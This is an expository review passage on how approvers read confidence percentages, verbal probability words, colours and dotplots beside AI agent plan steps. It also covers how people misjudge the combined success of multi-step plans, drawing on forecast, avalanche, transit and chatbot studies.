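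Suppose the agent makes 100 such purchases. Ninety go through, but thirty of those are for flights the travellers would have rejected. A displayed figure of 90% is perfectly calibrated if it means the chance that the purchase goes through, but only 60% of the travellers get a flight they want.

The approver also needs to know which cases the figure covers. The 90% could describe every step the agent marks 90%, only its flight purchases, or only purchases for trips like this one. A figure that is accurate for one of these groups may be too high for another.

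People might also read an agent's percentage the way they read a chatbot's. An approver might take 90% to mean that 90% of a step will be done correctly, or that the agent has already checked the fare. The first reading makes some sense for a step that collects ten hotel options, but not for buying a flight, which can't be partly completed. None of these studies asked people about a percentage beside a plan step, so it is unknown how common each reading would be there.

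### Does a vague understanding do any harm?

Numbers can be useful even when many readers can't explain them. Most people can't define a chance of rain precisely, yet they can decide when to take an umbrella. Perhaps approvers only need to know that a higher number is better. A review by Ripberger and colleagues offers some support for this view. In nearly all the studies they reviewed that compared forecasts with and without probabilities, the probabilities improved people's decisions, trust or understanding.

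Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for people to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who chose the standard meaning, 53.5% for those who chose the time meaning and 50.6% for those who chose the region meaning. These differences are small enough that all three groups would make the same choice for most forecasts.

The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues with more than 450 students. In the first, students had to say how much of the time and over what area it would rain. Only 43% chose the correct answer to both questions, "can't tell from this forecast". Students who answered incorrectly were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella.

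People who mistake a chance of rain for certain but partial rain are more likely to take precautions, and carrying an unnecessary umbrella does little harm. The same mistake about an agent's plan could discourage checking, because the plan's confidence is the chance of success rather than the chance of something people want to avoid. An approver who thinks that 90% of the booking will be right may expect a minor flaw that she can fix later, when there is actually a one in ten chance that the purchase will fail.

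Misreading the number changes an approver's decision only when the chance she requires lies between the chance she believes and the real one. In the example of 100 purchases, mistaking a 60% chance of a suitable flight for 90% does no harm if she requires only 50%, but if she requires 80%, she approves a purchase that she should check.

The interviewee who thought high confidence meant the chatbot had verified its answer said she wouldn't need to check it herself. Warren and colleagues suggest that people who interpret confidence this way are likely to check too little, but they didn't measure checking. The umbrella results don't show that misinterpretation caused the extra caution either, since cautious people might prefer interpretations in which rain is certain.

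A better test would use plans in which the events the percentage might refer to differ in likelihood, such as a purchase that will almost certainly go through but may be for an unsuitable flight. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the approvers what the percentage means, ask everyone which event they think it refers to, and record whether they approve, check or reject the plan at different stakes. If both groups made equally good decisions despite understanding the number differently, a vague understanding would be harmless in those conditions.

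### Whether explaining the number helps

Explanations have modestly improved how people read weather forecasts. In their third experiment, Joslyn and colleagues gave some students the usual chance of rain, some the same forecast with the chance of no rain added, and some a forecast with a pie chart. Adding the chance of no rain significantly reduced misreadings, probably because it made clear that rain might not fall. Still, only 52% of all the students in the experiment knew that the forecast gave neither the duration nor the area of the rain.

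In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) tested explanations of rain probabilities in two studies with 1,337 people in total. Stating which cases the probability referred to helped people understand it, but only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing the percentage with words did not help.

A poor explanation can add to the confusion. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that the Dutch weather service's website described the percentage chance of rain as a measure of the meteorologist's certainty, but then matched chances of 30–70% with rain "in some places". They proposed a clearer explanation that ruled out the common misreadings and said that at least a trace of rain follows three out of ten forecasts of a 30% chance. They did not test it.

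Warren and colleagues also recommend explaining what a confidence score represents, but they did not test an explanation. For the Lisbon flight, a note could read: "Of 100 flight purchases marked 90%, about 90 got the traveller a suitable flight and about 10 did not." This tells the reader what counts as success and which purchases were counted, and makes clear that the agent can fail. To write it truthfully, a developer would have to find out whether travellers wanted the flights they got, which a record of successful payments can't show.

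## How words, percentages and highlights change belief

An approver who knows which event a confidence display describes still has to judge how likely that event is. The display can raise or lower her confidence in everything the AI produces, or it can make her more confident when the AI is right and less confident when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from chatbot answers and public forecasts.

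### What people infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how people read explanations than of how well current models perform.

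The researchers first calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". They then had the model explain its answer. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence. The models' confidence varied widely across the questions, and they got only 50–63% of them right.

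The study measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the extra calibration error in people's estimates, and the discrimination gap is how much worse people are at telling right answers from wrong ones:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{people}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{people}}$$

The table gives both measures, along with results for explanations worded to match the model's confidence.

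| Measure | Model | Model's confidence | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they were also too confident overall. On the trivia questions, their overall trust in GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as the model's own confidence (a calibration gap of only 0.02), but they could barely tell which answers to doubt (a discrimination gap of 0.19, the largest of the three).

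A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, usually by opening with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It was also either long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence that gave the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, with no good evidence of a difference. Longer plans might reassure approvers in the same way, but this experiment didn't test plans.

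### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so a participant could see "I am not sure" before an answer for which the model's confidence was close to 100%. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which they happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

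In these selected ratings, the same phrases that had shifted belief regardless of accuracy helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, from 0.14 to 0.09 for PaLM 2 and from 0.19 to 0.09 for GPT-4o-mini. The calibration gap also narrowed for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and for GPT-4o-mini people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

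However, nobody in the experiment saw a full set of answers with matched wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. Even so, averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.20 and the AUROC 0.65, both better than with the usual explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

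Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave an answer after rating the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. An approver may be better placed, because she can reject a doubtful plan or ask a question without knowing the right plan.

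Confidence wording had a strong effect in the Steyvers experiment, whereas the marks in the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues changed accuracy ratings only slightly. This is possibly because Steyvers's participants saw 40 answers and could compare wordings, while Warren's each saw one screenshot. Someone who approves an agent's plans every day is more like Steyvers's participants, and someone trying an agent for the first time is more like Warren's.

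### How differently people read the same word

People can take "likely" to mean quite different probabilities. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers compared these ranges with the official ones, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

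Each reading's score is the overlap between the reader's range and the official range, divided by the whole span the two ranges cover. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of a span of 19, which gives a score of 53%. The average score was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)".

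Putting the same ranges in a linked table or a pop-up hardly helped, with overlaps of 39% and 40%. Only about half the people given either option used it even once. If a developer explains "high confidence" on a help page, many users will therefore probably never read the explanation. Even when the range was shown in brackets, 18% of people's best estimates fell outside it. Best estimates also varied more for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely".

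Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer. For "very likely", the answers ranged from 28 to 90.

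The forecasters may have given low numbers partly because avalanches are rare and dangerous. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters would consider even a 10% chance of triggering one high. "Likely to delete the wrong files" might similarly mean a lower probability than "likely to find a suitable restaurant". The question format may also have lowered the forecasters' answers, because they were asked only for a number of slopes out of 100. Members of the public who were asked the same way gave lower estimates than those asked for a percentage chance. Their average for "likely" on the slopes question was 50, close to the forecasters' 48.

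Individuals can misunderstand each other even when average interpretations are similar. A forecaster may use "likely" to mean 8% while a reader takes it to mean 80%, and neither would have reason to suspect a problem.

### How language models read these words

When an agent describes its confidence in words, it may also use a word for a different probability than the reader would. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions. They compared the answers with averages from a much older review of 20 studies of people.

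The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Weak evidence suggested that the difference was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

If a model uses words in the same way when it writes, its readers will tend to infer lower probabilities than intended. "Success is possible" would make an approver too cautious, while "failure is unlikely" would make her too relaxed. It is a big assumption that the model does use words the same way, because giving a number for a word is a different task from choosing a word to describe a plan, and a model may write "likely" without estimating any probability.

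The results also bear on whether a display should describe success or failure. If people read "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, their numbers for the two would add up to 100. In the older human studies they added up to only 85. Let *L* be the number people give for "likely" and *U* the number for "unlikely". A plan that is "likely to succeed" then has an *L*% chance of success, while one that is "unlikely to fail" has a chance of

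$$100 - U = 100 - (85 - L) = L + 15$$

To people, "unlikely to fail" would sound 15 percentage points more reassuring than "likely to succeed". For the models, the difference was only about 4 points. A model could therefore swap one phrase for the other and noticeably change an approver's estimate of success while barely changing its own. The human figures are averages for words judged in several older studies, so the difference could be larger or smaller for a real plan.

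Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50.

### Percentages and the evidence behind them

Percentages avoid much of the disagreement about what "likely" means, but people may not believe them. In an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, bracketed numbers helped people work out what the writer meant. Warren and colleagues had people rate an answer's accuracy and found that a percentage changed the ratings no more than a verbal label did. Both results could hold for an approver, who might understand the agent's 85% estimate and still rely on her own impression of the plan.

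A bare percentage also leaves out how much evidence supports it. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. For example, an agent could display 90% for a flight purchase because 9 of 10 similar purchases had succeeded, or because 90 of 100 had. The 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 60–98% in the first case and 83–94% in the second. An approver who needs at least an 80% chance of success has much better grounds for approving in the second case.

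Language models seem to be worse at describing how certain a prediction is than how likely an event is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models samples from simulated predictions and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrases when given the same input, but the phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. For instance, a model might use a stronger word for a lower probability. This problem was worse for certainty than for likelihood, and giving the models exact figures instead of samples did not solve it. Most of the models were small, so the results may not hold for the largest agents, but they are a reason for developers to display a number directly instead of asking a model to describe it.

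### Colours and categories

Coloured categories are easy to take in, but people may misjudge the distances between them. The European avalanche scale has five coloured levels, from "low" to "very high", and its designers intend each step up to add more danger than the last. Ebert and colleagues asked about 320 Scottish users of avalanche forecasts how likely a person crossing a large steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. Their average answers rose in roughly equal steps: 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. Only about one in ten gave estimates in which each increase was larger than the last.

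People also greatly overestimated the probabilities. For the middle level, one estimate cited in the study puts the chance of triggering an avalanche at no more than about 1% per slope if people take no precautions, but users' average answer was 46%. The response slider accepted only whole numbers, which made very low answers difficult, but that can't explain an average of 46%. Besides probability, the levels also reflect the size of avalanches and how widespread unstable snow is.

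The users ranked the levels correctly. If people read the green, yellow and red circles on Devin's coding tickets the same way, they would know that green is safer than yellow but might assume that yellow is halfway between green and red. If 90% of green tickets, 85% of yellow ones and 20% of red ones succeeded, people who assumed this would distrust many good yellow tickets.

### Frequencies and dots

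Designers can also show a probability as a count of equally likely outcomes. Kay, Kola and colleagues surveyed users of a transit app and then designed a phone display for bus arrivals based on this idea (*When(ish) is My Bus?*, 2016). One such display, called a quantile dotplot, places dots along a timeline, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so three dots before 8:05 mean a 15% chance that the bus will arrive before then. A passenger who wants to keep the chance of missing the bus to about 5% can get to the stop at a time with only one dot before it.

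Fernandes and colleagues tested ways of displaying uncertainty in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants decided when to catch a simulated bus and could earn more money by making better decisions, such as ones that shortened their wait at the stop. Some saw the uncertainty as text, others saw it in a graph, and others saw only a predicted arrival time. Quantile dotplots, one of the graph types, led to better decisions. This is stronger evidence than most studies of display formats provide, because the researchers tested people's decisions as well as whether they could read a probability from the display.

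Dotplots may not have the same advantage when an agent shows a single confidence for its plan. A bus dotplot shows a range of arrival times, so each passenger can look up the chance that matters to them. A plan confidence of 59% is a single probability. Showing it as 59 filled dots out of 100 might make the 41% chance of failure harder to overlook, but it adds no information.

A dotplot could be more useful for quantities such as the total cost of the Lisbon trip. If each of 20 dots showed an equally likely price and four were above the employee's budget, she could see that the trip had a 20% chance of exceeding it. A colleague with a larger budget could use the same display. The agent would need a reliable price forecast.

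Answering in frequencies can also lower people's estimates. In the avalanche study, people who answered in numbers of slopes gave lower probabilities for "possible", "likely" and "very likely" than those who answered in percentages. The researchers suggest that people may think of the avalanche first and then imagine how rarely it would happen among 100 slopes. Reading a frequency on a screen could have a different effect from answering in one. If an agent is overconfident, lower estimates might be closer to the truth, but only by coincidence.

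### Marks on words, reasoning or the whole answer

A chatbot's answer, like a plan, can be reliable in some parts and doubtful in others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters where the uncertainty appears. They recruited 192 Americans, mostly graduates without medical jobs, and randomly assigned 48 to each of four conditions. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the AI's answers or search the web before deciding.

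The text of the AI's answers was the same in all four conditions, but the marks differed:

- no marks;
- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer;
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

The scores for the whole answer and for the arguments came from asking the model, while the shading came from token probabilities. If a word consisted of *k* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>k</sub>*, its uncertainty was

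$$u = 1 - \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i\right)$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40% would therefore have an uncertainty of 40%. As with other scores based on token probabilities, a high value may mean only that several wordings were possible.

| Marks | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Own answers correct |
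|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Parts of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% (an odds ratio of 1.62). Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the highlights did not help people tell when it was wrong. This may be because a few red words made the unshaded ones look verified. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

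Marks on parts of the reasoning didn't change agreement but reduced outside checking. People clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, down from 56% (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, down from 34% (odds ratio 0.81). The paper's click rates vary between its analyses, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Web searches fell mainly when the AI was right, from 27% to 15%, and barely changed when it was wrong, from 33% to 32%. Link clicks fell by about half in both cases. People may have treated the diagram as a check in itself because it set out arguments for and against the answer.

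People were less confident in their own answers when they saw marks on the whole answer or on parts of the reasoning. The effect was small for the whole answer (0.23 standard deviations) and larger for the reasoning (0.40). Marks on words had no significant effect. People who saw marks on the reasoning also checked less, even though lower confidence might encourage someone to check more.

None of the marks significantly changed the accuracy of people's answers or their average confidence in the AI. But the marks may have made it harder for people to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Without marks, people rated their confidence in the AI 1.40 points higher on a five-point scale when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was 0.96 with marks on words, 0.82 with marks on the whole answer and 0.57 with marks on the reasoning. Villavicencio and colleagues report that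 the marks did not significantly change this difference, but they describe the test as covering only the conditions with marks, so it may not show whether marked answers differed from unmarked ones.

The experiment's design may also have limited how much the marks could help. The researchers did not calibrate the scores, and they chose questions to balance right and wrong answers, and high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was about as common among right answers as among wrong ones, nobody could have used the marks to tell them apart. The conditions also differed in format as well as in where the marks appeared, with a bar in one, a diagram in another and coloured text in the third. The diagram also restructured the argument, which alone might have made people feel they had less to check.

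### How much a phrase should change belief

These experiments suggest that how closely a display tracks the AI's accuracy matters more than its format. "I am not sure" helped people judge answers when it matched the model's confidence, but otherwise only shifted their overall belief. Length and red shading changed belief or agreement without improving people's judgement. The best evidence that a format improves judgement comes from dotplots of bus arrivals, which gave people real information about the range of possible times. Numbers in brackets help people agree on what a word means, but this is useful only if the numbers are informative.

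The studies tested answers and forecasts, not plans. A phrase that works well beside a quiz answer could mislead beside a plan, because an agent's confidence is usually less informative before it starts work. Suppose half of an agent's plans succeed, and it labels half of them "I am sure" and the rest "I am not sure". If the phrases have an AUROC of 0.75, similar to the models' confidence in the Steyvers experiments, 75% of the "I am sure" plans succeed, and 25% of the others do. If the AUROC is 0.60, nearer to what Kaddour and colleagues found before coding agents began, the rates are 60% and 40%. An approver's estimate should differ between the two phrases by 50 percentage points for the first agent but only 20 for the second, and she can't tell from the wording which agent she is dealing with.

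## How people combine the confidence of several steps

To decide on the Lisbon plan, the approver has to combine its five confidence marks into one belief about the whole trip. The marks alone don't determine what that belief should be, and people who combine probabilities in their heads are usually too optimistic.

### What five 90% marks imply

The 59% chance mentioned earlier for the Lisbon trip comes from multiplying the five 90% marks together (0.9<sup>5</sup>). This assumes that the trip needs all five steps and that they succeed or fail independently. Ten steps marked 95% give about 60%, so a longer plan with better marks may be no safer.

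Steps in a real plan are rarely independent. For example, an agent might plan 100 trips with five steps each, and each step might fail on ten trips. If all the failures occur on the same ten trips, perhaps because the agent had the wrong dates, the other 90 succeed. If no trip has more than one failure, only 50 succeed.

No other pattern of failures can give a result outside that range. A plan that needs every step can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, which sets the upper limit. For the lower limit, add up the steps' separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed this sum, because the sum counts a trip with two failures twice. For *n* steps with success probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*:

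$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\; P(\text{all steps succeed})\;\le\; \min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

For the Lisbon plan, the lower limit is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.9. The table gives the limits for some other plans.

| Plan | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 steps at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
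| 20 steps at 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 4 steps at 95%, 1 at 50% | 30% | 41% | 50% |

With 20 steps, the plan's overall chance of success could be almost anything, even when each step's confidence is marked. A single weak step narrows the range, because the whole plan can't be more likely to succeed than that step.

For two steps, the answer depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated. Lin and colleagues give the formula, in which ρ is the correlation:

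$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two steps at 90%, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the chance from 81% to about 84%.

Positive correlation seems more likely for agents, because an early mistake tends to cause later ones. In their simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that an agent that had made no mistakes so far was more likely than usual to get the next step right, with both models they tested. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the chance of getting every step right, except over the shortest stretches of a run. In chained questions, they found only weak evidence of a small positive correlation, in one of four conditions.

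If failures in travel plans also cluster, the Lisbon trip's chance of success is somewhat above 59%, and an approver who guesses 65% may be closer to the truth than one who multiplies the marks. Clustering can't explain why plans would succeed much less often than the product of their marks. A likelier reason for that is that the marks are too high.

### When multiplying the marks is correct

Multiplication gives the exact answer, even for steps that depend on each other, if each mark is the chance that the step succeeds once all the earlier ones have. Writing *S<sub>i</sub>* for the success of step *i*, the chain rule of probability is:

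$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_5\mid S_1,S_2,S_3,S_4)$$

"Book a transfer (90%)" could mean that the agent books a suitable transfer on 90% of all trips, or on 90% of the trips for which it has already found a flight and a hotel. If all five 90% marks have the second meaning, the plan has a 59% chance of success. If they have the first, the chance could be anything from 50% to 90%. An approver would need a label to know which meaning applies.

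Both the product and the limits assume that a failed step ruins the plan, but many agents retry failed steps. Suppose the Lisbon agent can retry each step once and the retry works half the time. Each step then fails 5% of the time, and the plan succeeds about 77% of the time. If the retry works nine times in ten, the plan succeeds about 95% of the time, which is above the 90% upper limit that applies without retries. Retrying doesn't help if it repeats the original mistake, as it would if the agent still had the wrong dates. If the 90% marks already allow for retries, counting them again makes the plan look safer than it is.

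The trip's chance of success can also be below the lower limit, because the plan may leave out something the trip needs, such as a visa. The trip can then fail even if every step succeeds.

### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated plan

Lin and colleagues prove that calibrating the confidence of every step does not guarantee a trustworthy figure for the whole plan. In their example, an agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time. It gives each step 50%, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%.

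Two steps can each be accurately marked as 50% likely to succeed, yet the plan's chance of success can differ from the 25% found by multiplying them. Suppose one coin flip decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the plan succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the plan never succeeds. In a travel plan, steps that rely on the same conference date would succeed or fail together, depending on whether the agent has the date right. If the budget covers a good flight or a good hotel but not both, success at one step would mean failure at the other.

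Lin and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if a step counts as successful only when the whole plan can still succeed afterwards. Buying an expensive flight would then be a failure if it used up the hotel money, even though the purchase went through. But nobody can observe at the time whether the plan can still succeed, and estimating that is as hard as estimating the plan's success in the first place. Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer with records of enough finished runs may do better to calibrate a confidence figure for the whole run directly.

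### How people judge a series of events

Psychologists use the term "conjunction" for an event that happens only if several others do. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. They judged the probability of the series to be closer to the probability of its parts than it was, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

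*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes gambles that closely resemble a plan. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time.

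Seven draws with a 90% chance of success each are like a seven-step plan with 90% beside every step. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this bias leads people to expect too much of plans. But the bets' chances of winning differed by only two percentage points, so people lost little by choosing the worse one. The choices also don't show how large the error was, since someone who estimated the chance of succeeding on all seven draws at 51% would have placed the same bet as someone who estimated it at 90%.

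Unlike marbles, the steps of a plan affect one another. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, used both repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them, and asked for answers as either percentages or chances. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led to overestimates. This makes it less likely that the bias is peculiar to marbles. When events are linked, the size of an error is harder to determine, because multiplying their individual probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

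### Experience with the separate events

An approver who uses an agent daily might learn how reliable each kind of step is. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether such knowledge helps people judge combinations. They recruited 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. The students watched 40 marbles being drawn from each of five boxes, which held different proportions of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given type from one box, and of drawing given types from two boxes at once. Accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. The 27 students who stayed for a second round saw 40 more marbles from each box and answered again.

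The extra experience made people better at ranking the pairs, raising the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.62. But their estimates for pairs were too high by an average of 18 percentage points in the first round and 17 in the second, while their estimates for single boxes were only three or four points too high. In about half of all answers in both rounds, people gave a pair a higher probability than one of the two draws it required, which psychologists call a conjunction error.

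If plans work the same way, an approver could learn exactly how often her agent's searches, purchases and bookings each succeed and still overestimate the chance that a plan containing all three will succeed.

### Seeing the separate figures

In their second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave 41 other students 100 marbles from each of four boxes in each of three rounds. The students first estimated the chance for each box and then judged 15 pairs. Estimates for the boxes stayed on the screen for 20 of the students, while the other 21 had to remember theirs.

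| Averages over three rounds | Estimates hidden | Estimates visible |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation of pairs | 20 points | 8 points |
| Correlation with true probabilities | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction errors | 58% | 41% |

The fall in conjunction errors was not statistically significant, but the other two improvements were. Some of the difference may come from the students, because the group with visible estimates judged single boxes more accurately from the first round, before the display could have helped them much. Their typical error in that round was 9 points, compared with 16 for the other group.

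Seeing the figures affected students differently. By the last round, eight of the 20 students who could see them made conjunction errors in fewer than 10% of their answers, while six made them in more than 90%. Those six were also the most consistent from round to round, applying the wrong rule more reliably with the figures visible.

*The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports a study in which 39 people online judged the chances of real possibilities, such as the United States opening its borders, making English its official language, or doing both. On half of the 16 problems, people judged the two events before the combination, and on the other half they judged the combination first. The first order is directly relevant to plans, because a display of step confidence also puts the separate figures in front of people.

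The researchers counted how often the three answers contradicted one another. For example, someone who gives two events chances of 70% and 75%, and both together 40%, implies a −5% chance that neither happens. The answers contradicted one another on 62% of problems when the combination came first and on 51% when it came last. Numbers picked at random would do so about 67% of the time.

Khemlani and colleagues' explanation is that people who already have two numbers can multiply them. This is plausible, but they don't report how often people multiplied in each order. Across both orders, people did so only 28% of the time. More often, they chose a number between the two figures. On average, they gave open borders a 15% chance, official English 46%, and both together 26%. Multiplying would have been wrong anyway, because the researchers had chosen events that affected each other.

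A plan display may help less than either experiment suggests. The agent supplies the figures, so the approver hasn't had to think about each event to produce them. Participants also had to give a probability for the combination, whereas an approver can click "approve" without forming one. And participants combined only two events, while the Lisbon plan has five.

In a second experiment with 18 people, Khemlani and colleagues found contradictions in 34% of judgements on a seven-word scale and 68% on a percentage scale. But using words for the steps may not avoid the problem, because a coarse scale also hides mistakes. Someone who calls each of five steps "probable" and the whole plan "probable" hasn't contradicted herself, even if the plan's chance of success is far lower than that of any step.

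### Three explanations, and a plan with one weak step

Nilsson and colleagues favour the explanation that people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one:

$$\text{estimate} = \beta\,p_{\text{low}} + (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{high}}$$

The weighted average gives the lower probability a weight (β) of 0.8, a value based on earlier work. For events with chances of 50% and 80%, it gives 56%, whereas multiplying them gives 40%. An average can't fall below the lower probability, so it always overestimates the chance that both events happen unless they are strongly linked. But it still ranks most pairs of events in roughly the right order because it stays close to the lower probability.

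Tversky and Kahneman attribute the same bias to anchoring, which means starting from one number and adjusting it too little. They once gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. An approver who starts from "90%" and lowers it only a little for the other steps would make the same kind of mistake.

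Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors. In their model, people judge a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with a small probability *d*. For an event with a true probability *P*, their average estimate is then

$$P + d - 2dP$$

Random error pulls estimates towards 50% from either side. Conjunction errors occur when it pushes the estimate for a combination above the estimate for one of its parts.

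The table shows what each explanation predicts for the original Lisbon plan and for a plan with one weak step, assuming independent steps. The weighted average was designed for two events, so for the second plan it combines the weak step with the other four at 95%.

| Explanation | 5 steps at 90% | 4 steps at 95%, 1 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplication | 59% | 41% |
| Weighted average (β = 0.8) | 90% | 59% |
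| Anchoring | Between 59% and 90% | Above 41%, and higher if the reader starts from a 95% step |
| Random error (*d* = 0.1) | 57% | 43% |

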